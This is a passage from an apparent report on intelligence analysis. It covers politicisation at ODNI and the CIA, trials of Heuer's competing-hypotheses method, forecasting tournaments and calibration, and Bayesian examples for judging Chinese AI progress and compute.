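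In its announcement, the CIA did not identify any mistaken judgments or explain which rule each report had broken. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, cites former officials who saw no bias in the three reports, only the policy priorities of earlier administrations. Writing about an administration's priorities does not in itself break the rules, since analysts are supposed to be relevant to the officials they serve. Stabile also argues that the report on women in extremist movements was proved right when an American woman received a 30-year sentence in 2025 for her part in a violent online network. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, objects that political appointees should not decide which analysis is acceptable. Without seeing the other 16 reports, outsiders cannot tell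 whether the board found real faults.

The 2025 dismissals are the more serious problem for estimates, because the officials lost their jobs soon after refusing to change a conclusion. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and cancelled security clearances teach analysts to keep quiet. If so, an assessment that supports the administration's view tells officials little even when it is right, because analysts might have endorsed that view out of fear whatever the evidence. The verdict of a panel chosen for its pessimism is uninformative for a similar reason. Fear of dismissal has this effect whether the administration would prefer to hear that China is strong, to justify spending, or weak, to show that its export controls work.

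### The office since 2025

The disputes were about people and control, and the accounts of them mention no change to the directive's text. ODNI had already amended it on smaller points, including a 2022 amendment that strengthened the position of the ombuds, an official who confidentially hears analysts' complaints of political pressure. The ombuds still reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration, who also runs the reviews of finished analysis.

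The office that applies the directive has changed much more. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Curlee and Feinberg report that the acting director, Bill Pulte, soon fired the head of mission integration and dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. A source told CBS News that the people who left ODNI in that round had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, is trying to bring some staff back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Banco and Landay report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026) that the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025 and has resumed on some of them. But in late November the CIA was still reluctant to lend the council staff, according to Intelligence Online's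 *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026). This would weaken a joint estimate of Chinese AI, because agencies that do not take part cannot record a dissent.

*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. Clayton now oversees the estimates of China's AI and helps shape the policies that those estimates could support or undermine. Just Security proposed a safeguard that would suit this arrangement. Under it, Congress would require disclosure whenever political appointees or their staff significantly change a major assessment, and the original wording would be kept on record.

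## Testing a structured technique: the analysis of competing hypotheses

ODNI requires American analysts to consider alternative explanations but doesn't prescribe a way of choosing between them. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed the best-known procedure for this, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Heuer (1999) offered it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as a remedy for confirmation bias, the habit of settling on one explanation early and then noticing mainly what supports it. American and British government handbooks recommend it as a structured analytic technique, a written procedure for exposing an analyst's assumptions and alternatives. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but most of the controlled trials since then have found little or no benefit.

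### How the method works

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarise the method in eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, though more than seven become unmanageable.
2. List the evidence, including evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
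4. Delete the items that don't help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Draw tentative conclusions, favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that may be wrong or misread.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

The fourth step depends on the idea of diagnostic evidence, which is evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the thickness of the tube walls was diagnostic and Iraq's secrecy was not.

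The fifth step is harder to defend. In the common version, analysts mark each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative marks. A hypothesis with four items strongly for it and one strongly against it scores −2. It ranks below a hypothesis with almost no evidence either way and one item mildly against it, which scores −1.

This rule favours hypotheses that predict very little, and the hypothesis that a rival is hiding something is usually one of them. Good concealment is compatible with nearly any observation, so little evidence will count against that hypothesis. Heuer took the rule from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can disprove theories but never prove them. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but analysts can rarely use one observation to disprove a claim about a single case, such as "this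 lab has a secret model".

The marks also have no fixed meaning, so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different answers. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against one hypothesis, which they all score at −5, and that three items count more strongly against another. The first analyst gives each of the three stronger items −2, scores the second hypothesis at −6 and prefers the first. Another gives −2 to two of them and −1 to the third, and gets a tie. The last reserves −2 for overwhelming evidence, scores the second hypothesis at −3 and prefers it.

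Finally, the table has no place for how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

### Fifty British analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the largest trial of the method on working analysts, which took place at a British intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts, with 14 months' experience on average, to learn the method in a half-day session either before or after the test. In the test, the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population, and how common each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. Combining these figures correctly gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, so the third tribe was the best answer.

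Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group.

Training did change how the analysts worked. They became much better at recognising which traits were informative, and 15 of them tested how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But only three trained analysts used the tribe sizes, compared with 13 untrained analysts, probably because the method has no step for using them. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

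The team published the probabilities separately, in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020). The trained analysts' figures were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the untrained analysts'. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the trained group and 154 percent in the untrained group. With so few analysts, that difference could easily be chance, so the trial is only weak evidence that the training did harm.

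Analysts who judge each explanation separately tend to rate all of them too high, including the worst case. If an analyst gives a hidden breakthrough a 30 percent chance, but the probabilities of all the explanations add up to 177 percent, scaling them to total 100 percent lowers that chance to about 17 percent.

Both groups did badly. The average analyst's probabilities were 23 percentage points away from the correct ones. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25 percent would have been 13.5 points away.

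### The other trials

In a 2000 paper, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses against less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). A 2008 study of 24 people found that the method reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in people who had it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with.

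Martha Whitesmith tested the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The method did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first or last. The possibility of deception had the most influence on how far participants believed a report. According to a reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024), the sample was seven British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London. A trial of that size had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it cannot rule one out.

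*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports an experiment in which 147 Canadians judged probabilities before and after using a technique. Heuer's method made their judgments less coherent and no more accurate. An alternative procedure that led participants step by step through the proper probability calculation did not improve accuracy either. Participants also tended to count two pieces of evidence as independent when one repeated the other, as analysts did with Curveball, and pointing out the repetition made this worse.

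Those trials supplied exact and reliable numbers, which real analysts seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel therefore asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge from vaguer evidence whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included background checks worded as "likely" or "highly likely" and informants of varying reliability. Those who used the method did no better than those who did not. Participants also treated uninformative statements as evidence. A report that there is a 50 percent chance that a suspect belongs to a gang favours neither answer, but participants tended to count it towards the gang because the report mentioned that answer. An official who reads that there is an even chance of a hidden Chinese model could easily make the same mistake.

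The newest trial tested whether the method helps people resist the interests of whoever hired them. Otzipka and Volbert (April 2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of a child's testimony in an abuse case, telling them they had been hired by the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Participants hired by the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those hired by the prosecution side did, and Heuer's method made no significant difference. The result is discouraging for agencies that might use the method to offset institutional loyalties, such as the Air Force's interest in a Soviet missile lead. However, the comparison group also followed a procedure that requires testing alternative hypotheses.

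Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested did not show it. In a separate experiment with 161 university students and staff, they found less bias when the table had hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns. Heuer's layout, with evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, did not reduce bias.

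### What defenders say

Defenders value the method partly because it leaves a record. In *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, Houck wants forensic scientists to adopt it because such techniques make reasoning explicit and open to challenge. The record would help even if accuracy stayed the same, since a reviewer could have seen in such a table that the CIA had left the matching Iraqi rocket out of its comparison. But the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst decided, and more than a third of the trained British analysts reached conclusions that their tables did not support.

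The British trainees had half a day of instruction, and most did not follow the steps. Longer training might work better, but it might also make analysts follow a faulty scoring rule more closely. In practice, agencies change the method. Under a British Ministry of Defence handbook, analysts judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, then add up the scores for each hypothesis. That is a better question than Heuer's, but the scores should be multiplied and combined with the starting odds.

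The untrained groups may also have known something like the method already. In the British trial, 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table in Heuer's layout without instruction. If his ideas have spread that widely, a trial will understate their contribution.

The most important limitation, I'd say for any reader, is hidden in the design of the tasks.

The British and Canadian trials gave participants a complete list of hypotheses, so they could not test whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise miss. In 2002, for example, few people seriously considered that Saddam had destroyed his weapons and was concealing that fact. Listing hypotheses takes little time, and the trials give no reason to avoid it.

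Welton Chang and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have warned that techniques aimed at a single bias may lead analysts to overcompensate, for example by becoming underconfident when they try to correct overconfidence. Butler's inquiry described something similar when it traced British worst-case estimates to analysts' reaction against earlier errors.

### Pooling judgments

Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' estimates more than training did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging the figures of only three achieved most of that improvement. Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from adjusting and averaging in their 2020 trial.

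Part of the gain from averaging came from the task itself. Averages of random numbers approach 25 percent for each tribe, which was a fairly good answer, and averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' judgments. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, while it did not improve rankings based on random numbers, so the analysts' judgments contained some shared knowledge.

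An agency could do this with little effort by asking three or more analysts for probabilities before they see one another's answers. It could also give more weight to analysts whose probabilities add up properly, but that did no better than a plain average in the British trial, and Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that such weighting sometimes reduces accuracy. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If fifty analysts had all believed in 1948 that the Soviets lacked uranium, their average date for the first Soviet bomb would have been precise but wrong. Forecasting tournaments have since tested pooling on real events.

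Brief training in probability also seems to help. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts similar problems before and just after a short lesson. Before the lesson, 53 percent consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable, and afterwards 83 percent did. The study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

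### A lab goes silent

The lesson taught analysts to sort imagined cases into groups and count them, and the same method works for questions about AI. Suppose a leading Chinese lab stops releasing models. An analyst thinks of four explanations, gives each a starting probability, and estimates how likely the halt would be if that explanation were true. The figures in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of silence if true | Silent cases out of 1,000 | Probability after the silence |
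|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed breakthrough | 5% | 90% | 45 | 10% |
| Weak training run | 30% | 60% | 180 | 39% |
| Commercial choice | 45% | 30% | 135 | 29% |
| Chip shortage | 20% | 50% | 100 | 22% |

Of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a concealed breakthrough, and the lab would go silent in 45 of them. It would go silent in 460 cases altogether, so about 10 percent of the silent cases would involve a breakthrough. Silence fits a breakthrough better than it fits any other explanation, but a breakthrough was improbable to begin with and remains the least likely of the four.

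Heuer's table cannot produce this ranking. Silence is consistent with all four explanations, so an analyst following his method would delete it, leaving every explanation with a score of zero. An analyst who breaks his rule by counting supporting evidence, as 19 of the 25 trained British analysts did, would probably rank the breakthrough first, because silence fits it best. An analyst who marks silence as mildly inconsistent with a commercial choice would rank that explanation last, although it is about three times as likely as a breakthrough.

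In this calculation, silence roughly doubles the odds of a breakthrough, and the probability would reach only 11 percent even if a lab with a breakthrough were certain to go silent. Officials who now think a breakthrough more likely than not must have given it about a one-in-three chance beforehand, or must think that the other explanations would rarely lead to silence. The starting probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation, and analysts can test them by checking how often earlier pauses at Chinese and American labs ended in an unusually strong model.

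A planner may still want to prepare for the 10 percent possibility, but a weak training run remains the most likely explanation.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the government then searches for a secret project at the lab and finds nothing. As with the submarine-detection system that worried Team B, how much this lowers the probability of a breakthrough depends on how likely the search was to find a real project. If it had an even chance, the probability falls from 10 percent to about 5, but if it had a one-in-ten chance, the probability falls only to about 9.

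Inspectors checking an international agreement to limit AI training would also need to know their chance of finding a hidden project, which they could estimate from the ways it might be detected. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which may show up in satellite photographs, power records or purchases, and people who work on it may talk. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that photographs or power records would reveal the project, a 20 percent chance that purchases would, and a 20 percent chance that an insider would. If these are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, so the inspectors have about a 55 percent chance of finding the project.

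That figure could easily be too high. A lab that takes secrecy seriously will probably both hide its purchases and watch its staff, so the methods will tend to fail together. A lab could also run the project inside a known data centre, where it would look like ordinary commercial work. Removing photographs and power records from the calculation to allow for this cuts the chance of success to 36 percent. Purchases would also reveal little if the breakthrough came from better algorithms and needed no unusually large run. Analysts who overlook these possibilities will be too reassured by a search that finds nothing, and will underestimate the rival.

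A positive result needs the same care. Suppose the search has a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret project if one exists and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm if none does. A report of a secret project then raises the probability of a breakthrough from 10 percent to about 53 percent, because innocent explanations were so much more likely to begin with that false alarms are nearly as common as real detections.

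## Forecasting tournaments with intelligence analysts

In the trials of Heuer's method, analysts answered questions about invented tribes and suspects. Other researchers have scored forecasts of real events made by government analysts and by volunteers in tournaments. The scores show how closely the stated probabilities match what happens, and whether the errors tend to overstate threats.

### How a score exposes inflation

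A Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a kind of event happens 20 percent of the time. An analyst who always says 20 percent will average 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16. One who always says 50 percent will average 0.25, and one who always says 70 percent will average 0.41.

If events happen with frequency p and the forecaster always says f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Forecasters can reduce the first term only by learning which events are more likely than others. The second term is the penalty for a wrong probability, so forecasting 50 percent for events that happen 20 percent of the time adds 0.09. Analysts therefore expect the best score when they report the probability they believe, and a worse one when they add a margin for safety.

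Forecasting tournaments penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, so calling a 20 percent event 40 percent likely is penalized as much as calling it impossible. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that blame is not symmetric in this way, and that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect praise. That is a reason to prepare a plan for the war while keeping its estimated probability in line with the evidence.

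Large exaggerations show up after relatively few forecasts. If an analyst gives each of twenty independent events a 50 percent chance and those forecasts are accurate, the probability that four or fewer happen is about 0.6 percent. It would take about a hundred forecasts to show clearly that an analyst was saying 30 percent when the true probability was 20 percent.

Exaggerated forecasts of rare disasters are harder to detect, because the Brier score barely penalizes them. Saying 5 percent when the true probability is 1 percent exaggerates the danger fivefold but adds only 0.0016 to the score on average. Reviewers should group such forecasts and count how many came true. If a hundred independent events each had a 5 percent chance, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that one or none would happen.

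### The Canadian analysts

Few intelligence agencies record probabilities that can be scored. The Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior officials, was an exception. Its analysts put a probability out of ten beside each forecast in their internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected the forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011, and had experts from outside the division record what happened. Of these forecasts, 1,514 had clear outcomes.

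The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074, while a forecaster who gave every event the same overall rate would have scored 0.24. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. To correct their main fault, underconfidence, the researchers moved forecasts of 75 percent up to 90 and forecasts of 25 percent down to 10, and made similar changes elsewhere on the scale. This cut the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

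Underconfident analysts overstate unlikely dangers. If they say 25 percent about events that happen roughly 10 percent of the time, they give officials a figure more than twice the real risk. The Canadian analysts were most underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers, where officials would be most likely to act on the forecasts.

About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, even in hindsight. Other forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted each of these as 50 percent, the average score worsened to 0.097, which is still good.

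Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the record showed unusual skill. They noted that 59 percent of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and 96 percent less than a year. More than half earned nearly perfect scores, so many of the questions may have been easy. Experts had rated the difficulty afterwards, when they could have known the answers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes covering 2,013 scorable forecasts, again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy. The most prominent judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest.

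### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a four-year tournament to find better ways to forecast world events. Five university and industry teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won.

About 1,600 people entered the tournament in its first two years, according to *Compromising improves forecasting*. Each gave probabilities on at least 25 questions and could update them as news arrived. The organisers assigned people to conditions at random, so they could tell whether a method worked or had merely attracted better forecasters. A one-hour online course in probability and common biases improved people's forecasts, as did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

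Individual skill was surprisingly stable. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The best forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a statistical model of these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it explained about 40 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. Each year the Good Judgment Project put the top 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams together, and they kept getting more accurate.

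The project's best pooling method gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then moved the combined forecast away from 50 percent. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. If ten people have separate reasons to think an event is 70 percent likely, their combined evidence supports a probability above 70 percent. A common formula changes a probability f into fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ), where a is larger than 1. The value of a that best fitted the Canadian analysts' forecasts was 2.2, which changes a forecast of 75 percent to 92 percent and one of 25 percent to 8 percent.

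That correction is dangerous without a track record to justify it, because a group whose members all rely on the same evidence has no reason to be more certain.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than the average intelligence analyst who had access to intercepts and other secrets. Many people have since repeated the claim, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds.

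Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues made the main comparison in 2015. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a classified prediction market where analysts traded and the price of a bet served as the group's probability. On 139 questions between the autumn of 2013 and the early summer of 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, confirm that figure but say that superforecasters were never directly compared with analysts. The winning method also drew on ordinary volunteers. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so its figure probably came from another source.

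Much of the gap between the volunteers and the analysts may come from how their forecasts were pooled. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) found that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 percent of it. A commenter on the review suggested that analysts may have bet outside their specialties, such as a Horn of Africa specialist betting on the rouble, so their market did not necessarily reflect expert opinion. The commenter also cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information, a tendency that may have made the analysts less accurate.

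The fairest comparison, market against market, was roughly a tie. Secret information gave the analysts no visible advantage on questions about public events. It could still matter a great deal for questions about what a rival is hiding, but the tournament included few such questions because organisers could not have scored them.

### What rounding costs

Analysts often resist giving numerical probabilities because they suspect that the extra precision is meaningless. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Value of Precision*, using 888,328 forecasts from the tournament. They rounded each forecast to the nearest category on scales like ODNI's seven bands and rescored it. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

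Forecasts also lose accuracy when they give the odds in words and readers have to supply the number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the odds of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a ten-year Canadian study, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that forecasts lost accuracy when readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves.

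This makes written intelligence hard to score. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner had analysts read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities they implied, then compared these with the classified market's forecasts. Critics of the study noticed that the analysts' interpretations closely followed their own opinions. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

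### Nearly 2,000 officials

The largest body of scored judgments by national security officials comes from surveys at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officers and civilians from more than forty countries, collected between 2015 and 2023. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and a few were forecasts.

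Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

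Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever claim the question contained. Some officials judged the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others judged the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. Officials will therefore probably give a higher chance that China has caught up if asked "Has China caught up?" than if asked "Is China still behind?" An agency could put each version to half of its panel and scale the two average answers to add up to 100 percent. If the averages were 44 and 66 percent, the adjusted figures would be 40 and 60.

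Before they started, some officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 averaged by those who had not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower certainty.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The table shows how often events happened in each group. The Canadian figures are approximate because they come from the formula that Mandel and Barnes fitted to correct the forecasts.

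| Group | Stated probability | How often true |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | 75% | About 90% |
| Good Judgment volunteers | 80% | 75% |
| Officials in Friedman's surveys | 80% | 55% |

Friedman's officials answered survey questions quickly and alone, while the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager and then to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made the analysts cautious, and Friedman agrees that an organisation may curb its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. The analysts also largely chose what to forecast, so they could skip questions on which they had little to say, whereas the officials had to answer the questions they were given.

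Accountability cannot be the whole explanation, however. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested 70 Canadian analysts without holding them accountable for their answers. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people, and gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. They were overconfident about the ranges, which contained the right answer only about 56 percent of the time, averaged over tests before and after a training course. On the true-or-false questions, where the researchers had also expected overconfidence, the analysts were underconfident by about 12 points.

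The same analysts were both overconfident and underconfident on the same subject, so the form of the question matters, and its difficulty probably does too. Before training, the analysts got 80 percent of the true-or-false questions right, and people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Mandel and Barnes found the reverse, with more underconfidence on harder forecasts, but their "harder" questions may still have been fairly easy.

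Analysts usually estimate China's lag as a range, and their most likely error is making it too narrow. An analyst who is 90 percent sure that the lag is between four and eight months should probably widen the range at both ends.

Training will not necessarily fix this. The three-to-four-hour commercial course in Kelly and Mandel's study lowered confidence on both kinds of question, which improved the ranges but made the true-or-false answers worse. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock complain that analysts' training draws attention to overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. An agency needs to know whether its own analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it tries to correct them.

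### Scoring inside government

Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence agencies do not systematically score their estimates. Friedman writes that the agencies have resisted proposals to do so, partly because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Between 2010 and 2020 the agencies sponsored both the classified prediction market and a pooling algorithm from the tournament, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that they struggled to work either into their analytic products.

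The American tournament inspired Britain to create Cosmic Bazaar, an internal government site where people give probabilities directly instead of trading bets, according to a press article in the forum thread *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. Turan, Hickman and Barrett urged the American government to use crowd forecasting for national security in *Collaborative Intelligence* (December 2024).

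Tetlock and Mellers think scoring forecasts could stop agencies from swinging between opposite errors. After a public failure, analysts learn to avoid the last mistake, so they just become quicker or slower to raise an alarm. American estimates of Iraq followed this pattern after 1991. With a long record of scored forecasts, an agency can see whether a new method reduces misses without adding false alarms.

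### From dated events to AI

Tournament questions have a date and an outcome that everyone can check, but many questions governments ask about Chinese AI have neither. Whether China has "caught up" depends on the test, and outsiders may never learn whether a lab had an unreleased model on a particular day. If a fifth of ordinary political forecasts had no clear outcome, the share is probably higher for loosely worded AI forecasts.

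Forecasts about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. Twenty forecasts about Chinese models may all depend on whether Chinese companies can still get foreign chips. If they can, most of the twenty may come true, so the results give much less evidence of the analyst's skill than twenty unrelated forecasts would.

Nuclear proliferation is probably the closest precedent for which intelligence judgments have been scored, since it also involves hidden programmes and technical progress. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 proliferation judgments in American National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

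When the answer to a question is secret, analysts can still be partly scored by having them forecast related events that will soon have public answers. For example, they could forecast whether CAISI's next evaluation will put the best Chinese model more than six months behind, or whether a Chinese company will release an open-weight model above a specified score by June. An agency could also test analysts on present facts about Chinese AI that it already knows and they don't. The officials Friedman studied showed much the same biases about facts as about forecasts, and analysts can get feedback on factual questions the same day. A bad record on such questions is a reason to trust an analyst less, though a good record doesn't prove that the analyst is right about a secret model.

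### How forecasts of AI have fared

The available scores suggest that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of their shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These errors are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models raised scores on all three tests.

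The institute's newer panel has already had one large surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The forecast did not rule out 2026, but if the yearly chance were constant over fifteen years, it would be only about 6 percent in the first.

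Panellists who gave high odds often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. One expert instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. The chief executive had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic but was closer to the truth, so forecasters can discount self-interested claims too heavily.

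Polls of forecasters need to be read as carefully as intelligence estimates. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, objected to how the institute reported the odds of slow, moderate and fast progress. It had asked people what share of the panel would choose each scenario, then described the answers as probabilities. Someone can expect 30 percent of panellists to choose the slow scenario without believing it is 30 percent likely. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary of a February 2026 survey on when AI would forecast better than superforecasters dropped the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a stake in the answer.

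Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may still estimate China's lag correctly if they underestimate American and Chinese models equally. But their forecasts of when a Chinese model will reach a fixed level of capability will be too late. Suppose a Chinese model needs 12 more points on a test of hacking ability to become dangerous to hospitals. An analyst who expects it to gain 2 points a month will forecast that this takes six months. If it actually gains 4 points a month, it will take three, even if the analyst was right about how far China trails the United States.

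## Estimating China's computing power: Huawei, smuggled chips and DeepSeek

Many forecasts of Chinese AI start from an estimate of China's compute, because compute limits how large a model a lab can train and how many people can use it at once. Some Chinese companies have good reasons to hide their chips, so outsiders have to piece the total together. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented. The total was equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Zakaria also wrote that the total was probably right to within a factor of ten but not much better, which implies far more uncertainty than that range does.

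### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By this measure, Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to just 224,000 H100s.

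Peak speed leaves out memory, networking and software. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data quickly, so it may be better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model to answer users). Huawei's chips tend to do worse than their specifications suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Using 0.6 instead of 0.77 for the 910C would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

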